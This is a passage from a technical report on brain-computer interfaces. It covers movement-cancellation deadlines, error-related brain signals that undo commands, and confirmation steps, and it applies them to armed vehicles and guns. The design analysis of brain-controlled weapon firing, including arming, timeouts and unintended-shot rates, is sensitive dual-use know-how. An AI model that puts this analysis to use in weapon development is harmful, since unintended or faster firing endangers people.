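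The researchers then work out how long before each movement the last beep came. Beeps are common well before a movement, because people did not yet intend to move and ignored them. There is a gap closer to the movement, because people who heard a beep at that stage cancelled. Beeps reappear just before the movement, when it was too late to cancel. The gap starts about 1.5 seconds before movement, which shows when people become aware of an intention to move, and ends about 130 milliseconds before movement, which is the point of no return.

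The difference between 130 and 200 milliseconds may be partly because one experiment used a beep and hand movements, while the other used a light and foot movements. Both figures include the time taken to notice and respond to the signal, so someone who changes their mind without an outside signal might have slightly longer to cancel.

The beeps themselves may have affected the results. In data from 16 people, Verbaarschot and colleagues found that beeps made participants act about 300 milliseconds sooner on average but did not alter the brain's preparation for the movement. The researchers had considered that a beep might push randomly fluctuating motor activity over its threshold. If it does, a late warning could make an operator act sooner instead of stopping the action.

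Later research also casts doubt on a fixed deadline for canceling a movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* notes that muscles sometimes become active even when people successfully obey a stop signal, so a movement can start inside the muscle and go no further. Its experiment places the point of no return at a level of force on a sensor. Blankertz and colleagues found a gradual transition and expect the point to vary from trial to trial. They warn that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether a person has passed it.

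### From brake lights to brake pedal

The table combines these results for a driver who presses the brake 660 milliseconds after the car ahead brakes, the average in Haufe's simulator study according to Scientific American's *Fast Brake*. The times are approximate because they depend on the assumptions that the leg muscles become active 150 milliseconds before the pedal moves and that the timings from self-paced movements also apply to a sudden reaction.

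| Time after the brake lights | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The car ahead brakes |
| 260 ms | A detector that saved 400 ms would apply the brakes |
| 310 ms | Last chance to keep the leg still, by the duel's estimate |
| 310–360 ms | The driver becomes aware of intending to brake, by Libet's clock |
| 380 ms | Last chance to keep the leg still, by Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate |
| 460 ms | A detector that saved 200 ms would apply the brakes |
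| 510 ms | The leg muscles become active |
| 530 ms | Haufe's detector, which saved 130 ms, would apply the brakes |
| 660 ms | The driver's foot presses the brake |

On these assumptions, Haufe's detector would usually act after the point of no return, when the driver can no longer keep the leg still. The driver would lose only the chance to break off a movement that had already begun. A detector that saved more than 350 milliseconds would act before that point, and possibly before the driver was aware of intending to brake.

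The time at which a person becomes aware of intending to move is the least certain part of the table. Libet's clock method puts it 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, and the beep method puts it up to 1.5 seconds before. The longer figure can't apply here, because the driver would have intended to brake before the car ahead braked.

A gunner who fires by imagining clenched fists has no such physical deadline, because no limb has to move. The gunner can cancel until the decoder registers the command, so the engineer who chooses the decoder's threshold and number of votes also decides how long the gunner has to reconsider.

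Designers could add a separate command that cancels the first. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* discusses this kind of veto for speech BCIs, where a user could stop a sentence halfway through. It would also work for a vehicle that was still turning, but not for a gun that had already fired.

A weapon would therefore have to wait before firing, long enough for the gunner to change their mind and for the decoder to detect the cancellation. At its faster setting, the implanted click detector took about half a second just to detect a grasp. A pause that long would be several times the 130 milliseconds that the braking system saves.

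### Why a false stop is safer than a false shot

Blankertz and colleagues conclude from the duel that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because people lose the chance to reconsider when the system acts sooner. They apply the same caution to their own braking research, where a driver may prepare to brake and then realise that swerving would be safer. In 2011 Blankertz told Scientific American that the group could not yet tell from the brain signal when a driver had made the final decision to brake.

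This conclusion may be too strict for brakes, since a car can undo most of the effects of braking by mistake. Suppose a car starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared when the detector responds, and releases the brakes if the driver has not touched the pedal within 300 milliseconds. A false alarm would slow the car by 2.4 metres per second, or about 9 km/h. That would be unpleasant, and risky if another car were close behind, but the driver could accelerate again. A rifle shot could not be undone in this way, because a bullet fired at 900 metres per second would have travelled about 270 metres in the same time.

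Braking early also usually helps when a collision is likely, even if the driver then decides to steer around the obstacle. But hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering, so the brake would have to release quickly. Even mild false stops would probably lead most drivers to switch the system off if they happened twice an hour.

The Berlin group's conclusion seems right for firing weapons. A false shot can kill someone, and saving a tenth of a second would rarely be worth losing the chance to hold fire. That tenth of a second might matter against an incoming rocket, but radar can trigger a response without waiting for anyone's brain to react.

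Early brain signals could still be useful for preparation. Blankertz and colleagues suggest that a car might tighten the seat belts when it detects that the driver is about to brake. An armed vehicle could turn a camera towards whatever catches the operator's attention, which would do little harm if the operator then lost interest. Turning the gun as well would be more dangerous, because any later false activation would fire it at whatever the operator had glanced at.

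## Using the brain's own error signals to undo a command

An operator who imagines turning an armed vehicle to the right and sees it turn left usually notices the mistake within a fraction of a second. The EEG then shows an error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response to noticing an error, whether one's own or the machine's. A BCI that detected this response could reverse the turn without another command from the operator.

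### How the brain responds to an error

Researchers using implanted electrodes first saw signs of an error-processing system in the 1960s, and others detected it in EEG in the early 1990s. After an error, the voltage over the front and top of the head dips and then rises, usually by a few millionths of a volt. In *Errare machinale est*, a review of the first decade of work on ErrPs in BCIs, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) trace the signal mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex. This area lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and helps to monitor actions.

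The timing depends on the kind of error. The table gives typical figures from the literature.

| What the person notices | Usual name | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Their own slip, such as pressing the wrong button | Response ErrP | Dip about 80 ms after the press, rise at 200–500 ms |
| A signal that their choice was wrong | Feedback ErrP | Dip about 250 ms after the signal |
| A mistake by another person or a machine they are watching | Observation ErrP | Dip about 250 ms after the mistake |
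| A machine doing something other than what they commanded | Interaction ErrP | Rise at 200 ms, dip at 250 ms, larger rise at 320 ms after the action appears |

These figures are only a rough guide. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, list three further types of error signal, which occur when a target suddenly moves, a movement goes off course or the person fails to reach a goal. They looked for a fixed sequence of waves for each type but found none, because latencies differed even between similar experiments. A detector built for one task may therefore need adjusting for another.

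Errors are uncommon in most experiments, so an ErrP might simply be a response to a rare event. To test this, researchers raised the share of errors to 40% or 50%. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, the ErrPs became smaller but kept a similar form, so rarity is only part of the explanation.

### From a noticed mistake to a cancelled command

The machine carries out a command or displays it, and the user sees the result. Software then takes the EEG from roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds later and keeps only the slow waves. A classifier estimates the probability that this segment contains an ErrP. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system cancels the command, reverses it or replaces it with the decoder's second choice. The system can also use the detected error to retrain the decoder.

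In an early test that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, two people moved a cursor one step at a time by imagining movements. When the software detected an ErrP, it moved the cursor back one step. The detector was right about 80% of the time, and the share of wrong moves fell from about 30% to less than 9%.

Users produce ErrPs involuntarily and without practice. But training a detector to recognize their ErrPs requires examples of errors. Most researchers get these by deliberately making the machine err in 20% to 30% of trials.

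### Spellers that cancel wrong letters

The most thorough tests of online correction come from spellers. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) tested one with 11 people. The speller flashed groups of letters, used the P300 to work out which group the person wanted, then did the same with the letters in that group. It showed each selection for a second. If it detected an ErrP, it displayed a red cross and started the flashing again.

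Schmidt and colleagues first trained a detector on a faster version of the task, in which people chose letters with a key and the computer deliberately got 15% of them wrong. In the real speller, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.79. A second detector, trained on the speller's own mistakes, reached 0.90. Both had false alarm rates of about 5%. The gap in AUROC is a problem for weapons because developers could not collect dozens of real accidental shots from each gunner and would have to rely on staged errors.

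With the second detector, spelling speed rose by 49% on average. That figure appears to be the average of each person's percentage gain, which gives a lot of weight to people who started out slow. The group's average speed rose from 1.7 to 2.2 characters a minute, or roughly 30%, and two people became slower. The researchers had also limited the number of flashes so that the speller would make many mistakes. When the speller selected correctly more than about 95% of the time, correction no longer helped, because false alarms wasted more time than the few remaining errors.

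A weaker detector can do more harm than good. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* (Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi, 2010) gives the counts for two people who spelled freely with correction switched on. For one, the speller chose 137 of 202 letters correctly. The detector caught 38 of the 65 wrong letters but also cancelled 46 of the correct ones. By the paper's measure of usefulness, correction made the speller about 13% worse for this person and left it practically unchanged for the other.

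Even so, the detector reduced the share of wrong letters in this person's output from 32% to 23%. That isn't worthwhile for someone typing a message, who has to re-enter a third of the correct letters, but it could be if each wrong output were dangerous.

The signal seems to persist under time pressure. In *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán, 2020), ten people had to judge each result quickly before starting the next command. They believed they were steering a speller by imagining movements, but the computer was replaying old recordings, with about 20% of commands wrong. Bevilacqua and colleagues analysed the participants' brain signals afterwards and detected ErrPs with an AUROC of 0.72, or 0.71 when a moving bar showed people which way the decoder was leaning. The bar often warned them that a mistake was coming,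 but they still produced an ErrP. The researchers concluded that a speller could not rely on ErrPs alone to handle errors.

### Errors during continuous movement

A brain-controlled speller can check for an error-related potential (ErrP) just after it displays each letter. A vehicle can go wrong at any time, so its ErrP detector has to run continuously, with the same risk of frequent false alarms as a command detector.

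*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes the first online test of this kind. Fifteen people steered a robotic arm towards a target by moving a hand on a table. A sensor tracked the hand, so only the error detection used brain signals. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding and jerked upwards by five centimetres. Software examined the latest 450 milliseconds of EEG every 18 milliseconds and registered an ErrP when two windows in a row exceeded a threshold. If it registered one after the arm had failed, the person regained control and could finish the movement.

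The system handled 70% of the error trials correctly, detecting an ErrP after the failure and none before it. It detected nothing in 86.8% of the trials without a failure, but those trials lasted only about two seconds each. With at least one false detection in the other 13.2%, the system produced about four false detections a minute.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted these false detections but did not let them affect the robot, so as not to interrupt the experiment. In real use, the arm would have stopped or reversed several times a minute for no reason. Each unexplained stop would itself be an error, and noticing it might evoke another ErrP in the user.

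In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020), the researchers then tried to avoid individual calibration. They trained one generic classifier on the 15 earlier participants, set only its threshold individually, and tested it on 16 new people, eight with spinal cord injuries and eight able-bodied controls. The system handled 46.9% of error trials correctly in the injured group and 56.4% in the control group. In trials without errors, it correctly detected no errors 71.9% of the time in the injured group and 77.9% in the control group.

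Many of the system's failures came from false alarms. Not counting detections before the arm failed, the system found an ErrP within 1.5 seconds of the arm's failure in 67.2% of error trials in the injured group and 71.1% in the control group. The system did no better than chance for five of the 16 people. For three of those five, a classifier trained on their own data would not have helped either, so some operators may be unsuited to this method.

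A supplementary table gives each person's "false activation rate", the percentage of one-second intervals that contained at least one false detection. This isn't the share of commands the system would cancel. During trials without errors, the rate averaged about 18% for the injured group and 15% for the controls. At 15%, the system would make at least nine false detections a minute. Even the lowest individual rate, 2.3%, works out to about 83 an hour. The individual rates are rough because each person's figure for these trials comes from less than four minutes of data.

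These rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the thresholds. They set each one to maximise the product of the two success rates, which treats a missed error and a false alarm as about equally bad.

Implants offer a more promising approach for vehicles. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) studied four men with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor using electrodes in the motor cortex. They defined an error as any period when the cursor was moving away from its target, and trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity that accompanied errors. This activity changed up to 80 milliseconds before the cursor began moving away from the target.

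Gontier and colleagues think the men may have anticipated the error. In three of the four, activity just before an error resembled activity during one. The activity before an error also contained less information about where the man wanted the cursor to go, so the classifier may partly have been detecting lapses in control, which would be just as useful.

Three of the men then used the system live. When the classifier detected an error, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. One man improved on every measure. Another, who had reached only about 37% of targets in earlier sessions, reached more of them but did not steer straighter. The third already succeeded nearly every time and gained little. The classifier also worked in tasks it had not been trained on, including holding a cup still with a simulated robotic arm. However, it needed recalibrating every day.

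Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain error signal, because a false alarm causes only a brief delay. A ground vehicle could slow down whenever its operator's brain activity suggested a wrong turn, but a gun has no equivalent response because it either fires or doesn't.

### When cancelling helps

Three numbers determine whether correction is worthwhile. Let p be the share of commands that the decoder gets right, s the share of wrong commands that evoke a detected ErrP, and f the share of correct commands that set off a false alarm. A wrong command gets through only if the detector misses it, and a correct command is lost only if the detector raises a false alarm, so as a share of all commands:

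wrong commands carried out = (1 − p)(1 − s)

correct commands cancelled = pf

In 1,000 commands, a decoder with accuracy p = 0.90 makes 100 errors. A detector with sensitivity s = 0.70 catches 70 of them and misses 30. With a false alarm rate of f = 0.15, it also cancels 135 of the 900 correct commands, so nearly two thirds of all cancellations are mistakes.

These values of s and f are realistic because they are close to what the generic classifier would have achieved with able-bodied people if the system had checked for errors only in the second or so after each command. The table keeps them fixed and varies the decoder's accuracy.

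| Decoder accuracy (p) | Wrong commands before correction | Wrong commands after correction | Correct commands cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 90 | 105 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 30 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 3 | 149 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, correction helps only when it catches more wrong commands than it cancels correct ones, (1 − p)s > pf. This simplifies to

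p < s / (s + f),

or about 0.82 with these values. A better decoder than that would make fewer mistakes in total with the ErrP detector switched off. The speller that Schmidt and colleagues tested could benefit up to about 95% accuracy because its detector raised far fewer false alarms, and because deleting a wrong letter takes extra time.

The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. If carrying out a wrong command does W times as much harm as cancelling a correct one, correction helps when

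W > pf / [(1 − p)s].

If the interface reads 90% of commands correctly, using error signals to undo commands is worthwhile only when a wrong command is at least about twice as harmful as having to repeat a correct one. At 99% accuracy, it has to be about 21 times as harmful. An accidental shot could easily be that much worse than having to repeat a command, though not always, since a gunner under attack may not get a second chance.

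Correction would also leave many unintended shots if a decoder's "fire" commands were unreliable to begin with. For a gunner who rarely fired, about half the shots triggered by the implanted click detector at its faster setting would be unintended (first row of the table). Even if the gun could wait for the ErrP before firing, 150 of the 575 shots it fired, or 26%, would be unintended.

The formula also assumes that s stays the same whatever caused the wrong command, which is doubtful in combat. A shell burst that made the decoder issue a wrong command would also fill the EEG with muscle activity and might distract the gunner from what the gun was doing. The detector could then miss errors when they were most likely.

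### Learning from error signals

ErrPs can also help a machine avoid repeating a mistake. If a decoder has only two commands and an ErrP follows "left", the user presumably meant "right", and the software can add that example to its training data with the label "right". With more than two commands, the ErrP indicates only that the choice was wrong.

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Each action has a score Q, which the software updates after every attempt:

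Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is a small learning rate. The reward r might be −1 if the software detects an ErrP and 0 if it doesn't. With the same values of s and f as before, a wrong action earns −0.70 on average and a right one −0.15. Any single detection is unreliable, but over many attempts the scores drift apart and the machine settles on the right action. Learning can therefore tolerate a poorer detector than immediate correction can, as Chavarriaga and colleagues point out.

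In one experiment they describe, two people each chose a destination for a simulated robot and watched it move. The robot used their ErrPs to learn a route, and found the best one in 92% of cases for one person and 75% for the other. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews more recent examples. In one, a robot used ErrPs to learn what a person's gestures meant. The ErrPs were detected with about 87% accuracy, and the robot learned better when detection was more accurate.

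For armed vehicles, this kind of learning should happen in a simulator, because the machine learns by making mistakes. Retraining a decoder in the field would also mean repeating its false-activation tests.

### What weakens the signal

An ErrP depends on the person noticing the error. An operator who looks away while the vehicle turns produces none. An operator who mistakes a farmer carrying a spade for a soldier with a rifle also produces none, because the machine has done what the operator expected.

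Small errors are easy to miss as well. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, propose using a BCI to train people to notice subtle mistakes in movement by targeting the positive wave of the ErrP. Such training might help operators who watch a vehicle through a camera, though they still could not see anything outside the camera's view.

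The signal also shrinks when people pay less attention. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which mental arithmetic reduced the ErrPs of people controlling a robot arm, and another in which boredom reduced them during a long search of a virtual maze. People also tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they watch a machine than when they control it. An operator supervising a mostly autonomous vehicle on a quiet night might be bored and only watching, which could make their ErrPs smaller.

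The effect of physical multitasking is less clear. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) asked 25 people to balance a ball on a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining hand movements. The cursor went the wrong way in 30% of trials. The average ErrP looked much the same whether the ball was light, heavy or absent.

Detection was still less accurate when people were balancing the heavy ball. A classifier trained without the ball had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% without it and 60.7% with the heavy ball, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the heavy-ball recordings raised accuracy to only 61.3%, although the drop from 67.6% to 61.3% was not statistically significant. Yasuhara and Nambu also excluded every trial in which the ball rolled out of its zone, so they did not test what happens when two things go wrong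 at once.

Noise and movement can produce signals that resemble an ErrP. The brain's response to a sudden sound is similar in shape, location and timing, so a shell burst just after a command to return fire might cause the system to cancel the command. Movement can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button in error trials but not in correct ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a contribution from the press.

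Evidence from harsher settings is limited. Chavarriaga and colleagues mention a study that recorded similar ErrPs during parabolic flights, in which gravity changes repeatedly. All 13 human-robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed took place in laboratories, and their average detection accuracies ranged from 54% to 87.2%.

### Cancelling a shot before it happens

A vehicle that turns the wrong way can turn back. The detector in the robotic-arm experiments learned from EEG recorded 300 to 750 milliseconds after the failure, so it usually needed most of a second to respond. At 36 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would travel about 7.5 metres in 750 milliseconds. That could be too far near a ditch or a crowd, but the delay would matter little on open ground.

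The brain's error signal comes too late to undo a shot. In *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), 38 people played a shooting game while researchers recorded their EEG. Shots at friendly targets evoked an error-related wave, measured from the moment of the shot. A real gun could use that signal to stop firing before a second or third round, which might save lives.

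ErrPs could prevent the first shot only if the gun showed the pending shot on a display and waited before firing, as in confirmation steps that use a preview. The hurried speller results are encouraging because people still produced ErrPs when they could see a mistake coming. The gun would have to wait about a second, and the operator would have to be looking at the display. With s = 0.70, three in ten unintended shots would still go ahead.

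The gun should therefore never treat the absence of an ErrP as permission to fire. The operator may have approved the shot, but may also have been looking elsewhere or be one of the minority whose ErrPs the software cannot detect. A robot that Achanccaray and colleagues describe used ErrPs more cautiously. When it detected one, it paused its drilling task and let the supervisor correct its choice of target with a hand gesture, which muscle sensors picked up. In a test with two people, ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate, but the combined system chose the right target 97.3% of the time.

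## Requiring a second act before the machine obeys

A confirmation step requires the user to perform a second, separate act before the system carries out a command. A gunner might imagine clenching both fists and then press a switch, and the gun would not fire without the press. If the system instead relies on an ErrP to cancel commands, the gun fires whenever the software misses the error signal.

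A hybrid BCI combines a BCI with another BCI or another input device. Most existing ones are for people with paralysis. A few experiments counted false activations with and without the second input.

### Coincidences and common causes

Suppose each step produces λ false activations an hour, and the gun fires if the second step follows the first within a window of w hours. If the two steps fail independently,

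unintended shots an hour = λ × λ × w.

The implanted click detector produced about 6 false activations an hour at its faster setting. If two steps each had that rate and a five-second window, their false activations would coincide 6 × 6 × 5/3600 = 0.05 times an hour, or once in 20 hours. EEG benefits much less because the two rates are multiplied, so a tenfold higher rate causes a hundred times as many false firings. Two EEG detectors that each produced one false activation a minute would fire the gun 5 times an hour. When limited to that rate, the EEG detector for self-paced fist clenches found only about a third of the clenches, so a gunner would get through both steps about one time in ten.

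Independence is a generous assumption. If a share β of false activations trips both steps at once,

unintended shots an hour = βλ + (1 − β)²λ²w.

| Share that trips both steps (β) | Unintended shots an hour | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 0.11 | 9 hours |
| 10% | 0.64 | 94 minutes |
| 50% | 3.0 | 20 minutes |

At 10%, the common causes alone account for 0.6 unintended shots an hour. Shortening the window would hardly help, because w appears only in the second term.

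Slow changes can also cause unintended shots. Suppose sweat loosens the headset for one hour in ten, and each step produces 60 false activations in that hour and none in the other nine. Each step still averages 6 an hour, but the bad hour contains about 5 unintended shots. The overall average is 0.5 unintended shots an hour, ten times the figure for steady, independent steps.

### Seven kinds of second step

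The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Second step | What it blocks | What it lets through | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the command | Brief bursts of noise | Disturbances that last or recur | About 1.5 s |
| Holding the command | Brief errors | Clenched muscles, a sustained thought | 1–4 s |
| A different mental command | Errors peculiar to one brain signal | Noise across the whole headset | One to several seconds |
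| Gaze plus brain signal | Commands while the gunner looks elsewhere | Stray thoughts while watching a target | Little, if the gunner is already looking |
| Muscle signal or hand switch plus brain signal | Decoder errors, mental rehearsal | A flinch that moves the same muscles | A few tenths of a second |
| Separate arm and fire states | Errors while the gun is unarmed | Errors while it is armed | Little, if the gunner arms early |
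| A second person | One operator's errors | Mistakes that both people make | Several seconds or more |

Repeating the command is the easiest second act to build, but the same decoder reads the same brain area both times, so whatever caused the first false activation may well cause another. A gunner who mentally rehearses a shot may also rehearse both clenches.

Holding a command has a similar weakness, which can be estimated from *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues, 2014). Twelve healthy volunteers wore a motorised frame that closed the hand while EEG software detected an imagined grasp. Each cue lasted five seconds, and closing the hand fully took 4.3 seconds of detection. When a red cue told the volunteers to keep the hand still, the frame nevertheless closed it more than a quarter of the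 way 45.9% of the time. False detections therefore often added up to more than a second within a single cue.

The largest of these unintended movements reached 62% of full closure, so requiring the full 4.3 seconds would have blocked them all. But it would also have blocked many deliberate commands, because the hand closed by only 64% on average when the volunteers were trying to close it.

### A different mental command

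The inner speech keyword is a separate mental act that unlocks a decoder. *The hybrid BCI* (2010) describes another, for a motorised hand support that opened or closed when the user looked at one of two flickering lights. When ten able-bodied people used the support without a second step, it produced four to five false activations a minute during breaks, when they were trying to give no commands.

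The researchers then added a brain switch, a detector for a single mental act that turns another system on or off. Users turned on the lights and the software that responded to them by imagining a brisk foot movement. *The hybrid BCI* reports about half as many false activations with the switch. For six people who used both versions, the rate during breaks fell from 5.4 a minute to about 1.5, which is still nearly 90 an hour. About a quarter of the switch's activations were wrong. The switch also did not confirm individual commands, so once it was on, any false activation could move the hand.

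Both signals came from electrodes on the same head, so a clenched jaw could contaminate both. The researchers also tried a switch that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, a signal that muscle voltages cannot imitate. This switch adds a delay of a few seconds. Only one person tested it, and it activated falsely in the first two of four runs.

### Gaze plus a brain signal

An eye tracker can select a target quickly, but people look at many things they don't want to act on. *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) notes that systems that treat a long look as a selection are especially prone to false positives. A natural remedy is to require a brain signal as well. In the typing system described in *Automatic artefact removal in a self-paced hybrid brain-computer interface system*, the user looks at a key for a set time and then attempts to extend a hand to click it.

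A gun that worked this way would not fire if the gunner imagined a clench while looking at a map. It would protect less well against a stray thought about firing, because a gunner is most likely to have that thought while watching a target.

The two steps may also be less separate than they look. In *A Hybrid Gaze–Motor Imagery BCI Framework for Effective Decision Communication* (Reddy, Wong-Lin and Meena, 2026), 15 people looked at a target and confirmed it by imagining a right-hand movement. Eye tracking alone identified the target about 75% of the time. Software distinguished confirmation from rest almost perfectly with all 16 EEG electrodes, but its accuracy fell to around 70% with only the three over the motor cortex.

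Most of the useful information therefore came from elsewhere on the head. It may have come from vision or eye movements, although the researchers used software to remove eye signals. If so, the confirmation step was partly detecting the gaze a second time. The classifier distinguished resting from imagining while looking at a target, so the results don't show what it would do when someone looked at a target without imagining anything.

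A system can also simply require the user to look at the screen. George and colleagues mention a P300 system that paused whenever the EEG showed no response to a constant flicker on the screen, a sign that the user had looked away.

### Eye movements, muscles and hand switches

Witkowski and colleagues also tested a version in which the volunteers could reopen the hand by looking fully to the left or right. This reduced the share of red cues on which the hand unintentionally closed more than a quarter of the way from 45.9% to 10.1%, while deliberate closing barely changed. But the eye movement was a veto on a command the hand had already begun to obey, and it worked because the hand, unlike a gun, took seconds to act.

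Eye signals can also come first. In *A Hybrid BCI Based on SSVEP and EOG for Robotic Arm Control*, a triple blink operates a switch, flickering targets select a command and a wink cancels it. The switch produced 0.01 false activations a minute, or 0.6 an hour. If it were paired with an independent brain signal that produced 6 an hour, an unintended shot would occur about once in 200 hours. But the switch's rate was measured on people watching a screen in a laboratory, and smoke or dust could make a soldier blink repeatedly.

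For an able-bodied gunner, an ordinary hand switch is probably better than any of these. Electrical noise at the scalp can't trigger it, and it could sit on a rifle's grip so the gunner never has to let go of the weapon. But someone with a finger free to confirm a shot could also use it to order the shot, so the most sensible division may be to use the brain signal to steer the vehicle or select a target and leave firing to the hand.

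### Arming, firing and the timeout

Combat aircraft have a master arm switch that the pilot must turn on before the trigger can release a weapon. A BCI can have an armed state too. *Feasibility of a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface for Advanced Functional Electrical Therapy* describes a system that stimulates a patient's muscles to produce a grasp. The patient selects a grasp by looking at a flickering light. The software then accepts an imagined movement for five seconds and ignores it at any other time.

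That system also treats a simultaneous rise in power at all three flicker frequencies as noise and selects nothing. A weapon's software could likewise block firing when the signals for several commands rise together.

The earlier formula covers only cases in which both activations are false. A gunner may also arm the gun deliberately and then decide not to fire. If the firing step produces 6 false activations an hour, each five-second armed period carries a 0.8% risk of an unintended shot. Ten of these periods an hour would add 0.08 unintended shots, more than the 0.05 from two false activations coinciding. Leaving the gun armed for a minute would raise the risk to nearly 10% each time.

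### A second person

*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a paralysed man in California used brain implants to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan. The researchers relied on other people for safety. Staff first had to switch on remote control, and a safety driver in the car could hold the brake or end remote control with the parking brake. The researchers also capped the speed at 4 miles an hour.

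The man watched the car on video and saw it respond an average of 1.3 seconds after his command at one test site and 0.75 seconds at the other. The safety driver, who was there to intervene, had no such delay. A second person controlling a weapon would instead need to approve each shot before it was fired.

Requiring a second person to confirm the command would block a false activation from the gunner's headset. It would not help if both people misread the same video, and if they sat in the same trench, one shell could startle both. It would also need a reliable link and another trained operator, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that one soldier could control many machines.

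### Designing the steps around a startle

A shell burst is an especially serious risk because it affects so much of the body at once that it could trigger both steps. Using a different body system for the second step is sensible but may not be enough. *The hybrid BCI* describes a switch that responds to the change in heart rate after a sharp breath in, and a startled soldier may well gasp. *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces* cites evidence that anxiety affects both heart and brain signals.

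The second step should be an action that a startle does not produce, and preferably one that it interrupts. Squeezing a grip is a poor choice because a flinch may clench the hand. A steady gaze is better because a startle shuts the eyes, which interrupts eye tracking.

The system should also enforce a gap between the steps that is longer than the startle. Two seconds would outlast the first muscle bursts and the brain's response to the bang, though some people might stay tense for longer. The system should accept the second signal only if it stops and starts again after the gap, so that a hand still clenched from the flinch does not confirm the command.

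A gap between the two steps keeps a single shell from triggering both, but a series of shells could still fire the gun. Suppose six shells a minute land nearby at random, and each has a 10% chance of triggering either step. On average, half a shell would land in each five-second window after the gap, so the 360 shells in an hour would cause about 360 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.8 unintended shots. A microphone or motion sensor on the helmet could disarm the gun after every bang. The gunner would have to start the firing command again, but could keep steering the vehicle.

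A confirmation switch is still vulnerable to the StartReact effect, in which a sudden loud noise triggers a movement that a person has already prepared. A gunner who is about to confirm could be startled into pressing the switch. Requiring the gunner to hold it for a full second would help, because a startled gunner could still let go.

### Vehicles that refuse a command

Under shared control, onboard sensors and software can modify or refuse the operator's commands. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered (27%) explicitly discussed shared control. The main uses were emergency stopping, obstacle avoidance and partly autonomous navigation. Shared control can also reduce the operator's effort. According to *EEG-Based BCI Control Schemes for Lower-Limb Assistive-Robots*, an earlier brain-controlled wheelchair was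 tiring to use because it needed continuous commands.

In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia* (Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues, 2022), three paralysed men steered a wheelchair through a cluttered hospital room by imagining hand or foot movements. A camera and a laser measured the distance d in metres to the nearest obstacle, and the software set the forward speed in metres a second to

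v = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(d − 0.2)/0.8)).

The wheelchair moved at about 0.13 metres a second when it was one metre from a bed, and stopped at 20 centimetres. A turn command created a virtual target one metre away, 45 degrees to the left or right. The software steered towards this target and away from obstacles, so a mistaken command to turn into a bed would not cause a crash.

Tonin and colleagues then simulated the same route using each man's accuracy and speed. The wheelchair reached 72.5% of its waypoints with shared control and 45.8% without it. It slowed for obstacles in both versions, so the difference reflects better steering and does not measure collisions avoided. Given random commands, the wheelchair failed to complete the route, which shows that the user's commands still mattered.

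An armed vehicle would need to detect obstacles much further ahead, and its operator might sometimes have to drive through a fence on purpose. A confirmation step would be a good way to override the software when it blocks such a command. Shared control also can't catch a false command that is safe for the vehicle, such as a turn onto an empty road. It doesn't transfer well to a gun, because software can stop a gun from firing in certain directions, but a clear line of fire doesn't show that the gunner meant to shoot.

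Commands to stop should not need confirmation. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* describes a wheelchair whose user chose a destination with a slow P300 system and stopped with a faster one based on imagined movement. The driver in Zou and colleagues' study could stop a simulated car with a single click, and he reacted in 290 milliseconds on average in a braking test. In a simpler reaction test, the click had a specificity of only 73.3%, counting mistimed clicks as false. Specificity that low would be unacceptable for a weapon's trigger, but an unnecessary stop at walking pace does little harm.

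### Lost speed and automatic confirmation

Confirmation removes the speed for which an army might want a BCI, because almost any confirmation step takes longer than the tenth of a second saved by bypassing the hand. But most of these schemes still keep the hands free. A gunner can also arm the gun early, so that only the last act delays the shot. If even that act takes too long, an ordinary trigger would be quicker.

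Habit is a harder problem. People dismiss computer warnings without reading them, and a gunner who confirms hundreds of commands a day may come to perform both acts as one. The second step would still block most random noise, but the gunner would no longer use it to reconsider. Mental rehearsal might also start to include both acts. None of the hybrid experiments tested for these effects.

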